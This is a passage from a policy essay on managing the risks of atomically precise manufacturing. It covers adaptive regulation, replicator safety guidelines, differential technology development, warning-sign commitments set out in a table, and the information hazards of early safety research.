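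Governments could sometimes improve control by imposing limits before they know exactly which limits are right. The article gives the example of gene-editing kits that cost about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists own such kits, a government can either act earlier in the chain of research and distribution or hope that nothing goes wrong. Because early limits will often be wrong, regulators must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them. The article therefore proposes giving technical agencies more authority, including some power to define which technologies a rule covers.

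That power would help with a technology as loosely defined as APM. Researchers have easily worked around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, and an agency could update a definition faster than a parliament. But the article acknowledges that this would move power from elected bodies towards experts, and companies would need a way to challenge decisions. A government could set up the agency early and give it power over laboratories only once there was something specific to regulate.

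### Building safety into the machines

Designers can make some accidents much less likely. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for APM. The version they published in 2000 says that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It suggests several ways to ensure this:

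- The machine needs an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so it stops working if it escapes.
- It can copy itself only while it receives instructions by broadcast.
- If it carries its own blueprint, encryption turns any copying error into nonsense, so the machine can't evolve.
- It stops working on a set date.

The guidelines also call for replicating systems to record what they do, so that investigators can trace them. Freitas and Merkle thought broadcast control alone would almost eliminate the chance of a machine copying itself outside a highly artificial setting.

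Safeguards have to be extremely reliable when the machines are so small, because even a kilogram contains a huge number of them. If three independent safeguards each fail in one machine in a million, all three will fail in one machine in 10¹⁸. A kilogram of Freitas's simplest self-copying machines, with about 70 million atoms each, would contain about 7 × 10¹⁷ machines, so three kilograms would probably include a couple with no working safeguard. Those machines wouldn't necessarily spread, since they would still need to get raw materials and energy outdoors, but it would be safer not to build free-roaming replicators at all.

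Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that nanotechnology manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. Their paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arranged the specialised devices of Drexler's factory in a hierarchy where small tools make parts and larger tools join them, so no tool has to copy itself. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, writes that a tool removed from such a factory would stop working, like a light bulb pulled from its socket. Drexler wrote in Times Higher Education that such systems would also be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones. If so, the safer design would not slow progress, and manufacturers would have a commercial reason to choose it.

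This removes the main route to an accident, but it doesn't stop people from misusing the factory. Jacobstein says the main risks come from what people make, including large quantities of cheap, very strong conventional weapons. He also thinks a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that survive outdoors. Phoenix took a similar view in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). He didn't consider grey goo the main threat, because it has no practical use and would require several difficult advances, such as a tiny mobile factory that could gather and process its own materials. But he thought someone would probably try to make it eventually.

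*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed preventing misuse with a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control. The controller could refuse to let it make weapons. This would work against ordinary users, but not against someone who built a factory without these restrictions or a controller who wanted the weapons.

Patent owners might also control access by refusing to license dangerous uses. Wen (2024), in *Differential Nanotechnology Development*, points out that they would need expensive microscopes to prove that someone had copied a nanoscale invention. They may therefore prefer to keep their inventions secret, which would make progress harder to follow.

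Design rules protect people only if developers adopt them. The drafters hoped that organisations sponsoring research would adopt the guidelines, but Jacobstein admits that their open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made it difficult to get them accepted. He later turned them into scorecards that researchers, companies and governments use to rate themselves from 0 to 5, though a developer in a hurry could give itself a higher score than it deserves. Bill Joy suggested requiring developers to buy insurance, which would at least give insurers a financial reason to check on them.

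The guidelines argue against a ban on the grounds that even a 99.99% effective one would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. The same argument applies to voluntary design rules. They can keep careful people from causing accidents, but people who want to do harm will ignore them.

### Speeding up protection

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of slowing all technology. Defences are useful even if some people ignore every rule. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) applied the idea to nanotechnology and wanted defences to be ready before many independent powers had the means to attack.

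Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), turned this into a principle for funders, companies and regulators. Some technologies reduce the risks of others, as a vaccine does for a pathogen, and some are safer substitutes. As a precedent, they cite governments promoting low-emission technology ahead of dirtier alternatives. The principle requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

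The order in which a weapon and its defence arrive matters more than the dates. If a new weapon would arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 25, people would be exposed for five years. A project that brings the defence forward by three years and the weapon by one would cut the exposure to three years. If it brought the weapon forward by three years and the defence by one, the exposure would rise to seven. So a protective project doesn't have to be free of dangerous uses, but its funder has to judge whether it will speed up the defence more than the weapon.

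It is often very hard to tell in advance whether a defensive measure will help only defenders. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example of promoting defense from China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical. But a ruler with strong walls at home can also send more of his army abroad.

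Cheaper microscopes for nanoscale objects raise the same problem. Wen suggests developing them so that patent owners can detect copying, and they might also help weapons inspectors. But Phoenix lists cheaper ways of seeing such objects among the advances hobbyists would need to build APM, because hobbyists may now be unable to see what they have made.

Defences against grey goo can be dangerous themselves. Jacobstein discusses an "immune system" of machines that would detect and disable hostile replicators, and thinks some of these machines may have to be replicators too. He accepts that an attacker might reprogram such a system to attack itself, as in an autoimmune disease.

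Experts can change their minds about which path is safer. By 2014 Phoenix said he had reversed his earlier position and now preferred open development of APM by a community of hobbyists and academics to a secret government programme. He expected open development to be more gradual, to have no military component and to make it less likely that one country would gain a dangerous lead. A funder who had followed his earlier advice might have supported what he came to see as the more dangerous path.

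The safest choices are defences that would be useful however the weapon was made and would do little to help anyone build a nanofactory. Faster vaccine production would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, and monitors for dust or unusual heat wouldn't show anyone how to place atoms. A funder can start on these now, and they would be useful even if APM never arrives, though the money would no longer be available for other work.

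### Warning signs and advance commitments

More expensive measures can wait for evidence that APM is getting closer. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin proposed identifying the most important research groups, the main bottlenecks and the breakthroughs that would remove them. A government could also decide in advance how it would respond to each breakthrough, so that it wouldn't have to start debating its response from scratch.

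Most of the signs in the table come from Snodin and Phoenix. The responses are illustrations of what a government could promise.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers use protein structures to hold molecules in position while they react | The soft route has taken an early step | Update forecasts and pay for full-time monitoring |
| Molecular motors drive machines that build objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across | Programmed assembly works, but slowly | Train inspectors and test the design rules |
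| Specialists come to agree that a published route to a nanofactory would work | Many more people and states will join in | Begin talks on inspections and shared limits |
| A simple factory works under the control of an outside computer | Factories that make factories may follow | Make the design rules compulsory |
| Factories have built-in nanoscale computers, assembly lines and strong, conductive materials | Rapid self-copying is close | Limit how fast the total mass of such machinery can grow |
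| Several relevant researchers stop publishing | Someone may have started a secret programme | Investigate through intelligence and diplomatic channels |

The early signs don't justify strict limits. Phoenix expected the first motor-driven machines to place billions of molecules a second and thought this stage might last five to ten years. Even at ten billion atoms a second, making a gram of carbon would take about 160,000 years. Inspectors would have time to learn about the machines before anyone could use them to make large numbers of weapons.

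A warning can also be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a nanofactory is less than ten years away, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of the cases where it is that close and 10% of the cases where it isn't. Seeing the sign should raise the estimate to about 30%, so the nanofactory is still probably at least ten years away. That chance is a good reason to hire more people, though not to close laboratories.

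The last sign in the table is the least reliable. Phoenix was less confident than Snodin that outsiders would spot it, because a government could hire competent but little-known physicists and chemists, whose silence nobody would notice. It could also design later machines in advance and build them as soon as the tools were ready. He thought such a programme might give no warning, so monitoring could fail in the case he feared most, and a government can't rely on it alone.

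Commitments can fail even when the warning is clear. A developer that pauses alone gives up its lead, and the danger may be just as great if a rival continues. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

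Promises to prepare should be easier to keep, because training inspectors doesn't put any developer behind its rivals. The rules for recombinant DNA that followed Asilomar are an encouraging case. Jacobstein reports that privately funded researchers continued to submit their plans for review although they didn't have to. But the review was a small burden, and regulators relaxed the rules as the evidence improved. A promise to stop work on a valuable technology would need more support. Rivals would have to make the same promise, and someone other than the developers would have to decide when the sign had appeared.

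Governments now face this timing problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. One way to avoid this choice is to commit in advance to act if certain warning signs appear, which works only if the signs appear early enough and people keep their commitments.

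### How early safety work can do harm

The most obvious danger is publicity, because APM gets so little attention that a few prominent warnings could noticeably increase interest in building it. Snodin was especially worried about talk of military uses, which could steer development towards weapons. A public warning sign could have the same effect. Phoenix thought that a group claiming to have a credible path to APM could speed up the whole field, so a government that announced such a breakthrough to prompt talks might also set off a race to build it.

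Safety research can also produce information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information. To estimate when APM might arrive, a researcher may have to work out the most promising technical routes, and a developer could use the same work as a plan. Keeping the work private also has drawbacks. Snodin found that conversations with people who want to speed up the technology are often very helpful, but they are the people from whom he might most want to keep such a plan.

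A poor first concept can mislead people for years. Drexler complained in 2004 that talk of grey goo had distracted from more serious issues, such as competition between states. Such talk may also have influenced the guidelines. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, drew a flowchart of what they cover, and its first question is whether a technology replicates itself. If it doesn't, the chart allows anything that is ecologically healthy, safe for workers and the public, and no threat to national security. A weapons factory that can't copy itself would therefore avoid most of the detailed rules and face only a broad national security test.

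Early advice can also lead to bad laws. Snodin warned that a policy might look good after a brief investigation but prove harmful once it was hard to reverse. Clumsy advice could also make officials less willing to listen next time. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce the first problem, though it might expire just as the danger was growing.

Snodin's safeguards rely mostly on choosing the right people. Researchers need good judgement and a network of colleagues who can advise them. Funders could ask them not to share work outside a trusted circle until particular people approve. He also wanted them to remember the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each take the same step alone. If five researchers separately discover something dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, there is a 41% chance that at least one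 will publish it.

Requiring everyone's approval creates the opposite problem. If the discovery is harmless and useful, and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will block it.

A trusted circle also makes errors harder to find. Freitas published his calculation of how fast grey goo could spread, so Finney and McCluskey could point out its weaknesses. Collingridge was suspicious of secrecy and of fields dominated by a few experts. Genus and Stirling cite his example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. With only a few people working on APM's dangers, one person's mistake could easily become the accepted view.

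The risk from publishing depends on the kind of work. A forecast of when APM might arrive, with its reasons, is of little help to a developer, and publishing it lets critics correct it. A detailed plan for building the first machines is more dangerous to publish. Researchers could publish the forecast and keep the plan private, but they should still show the plan to an expert outside their circle who is likely to disagree with them.
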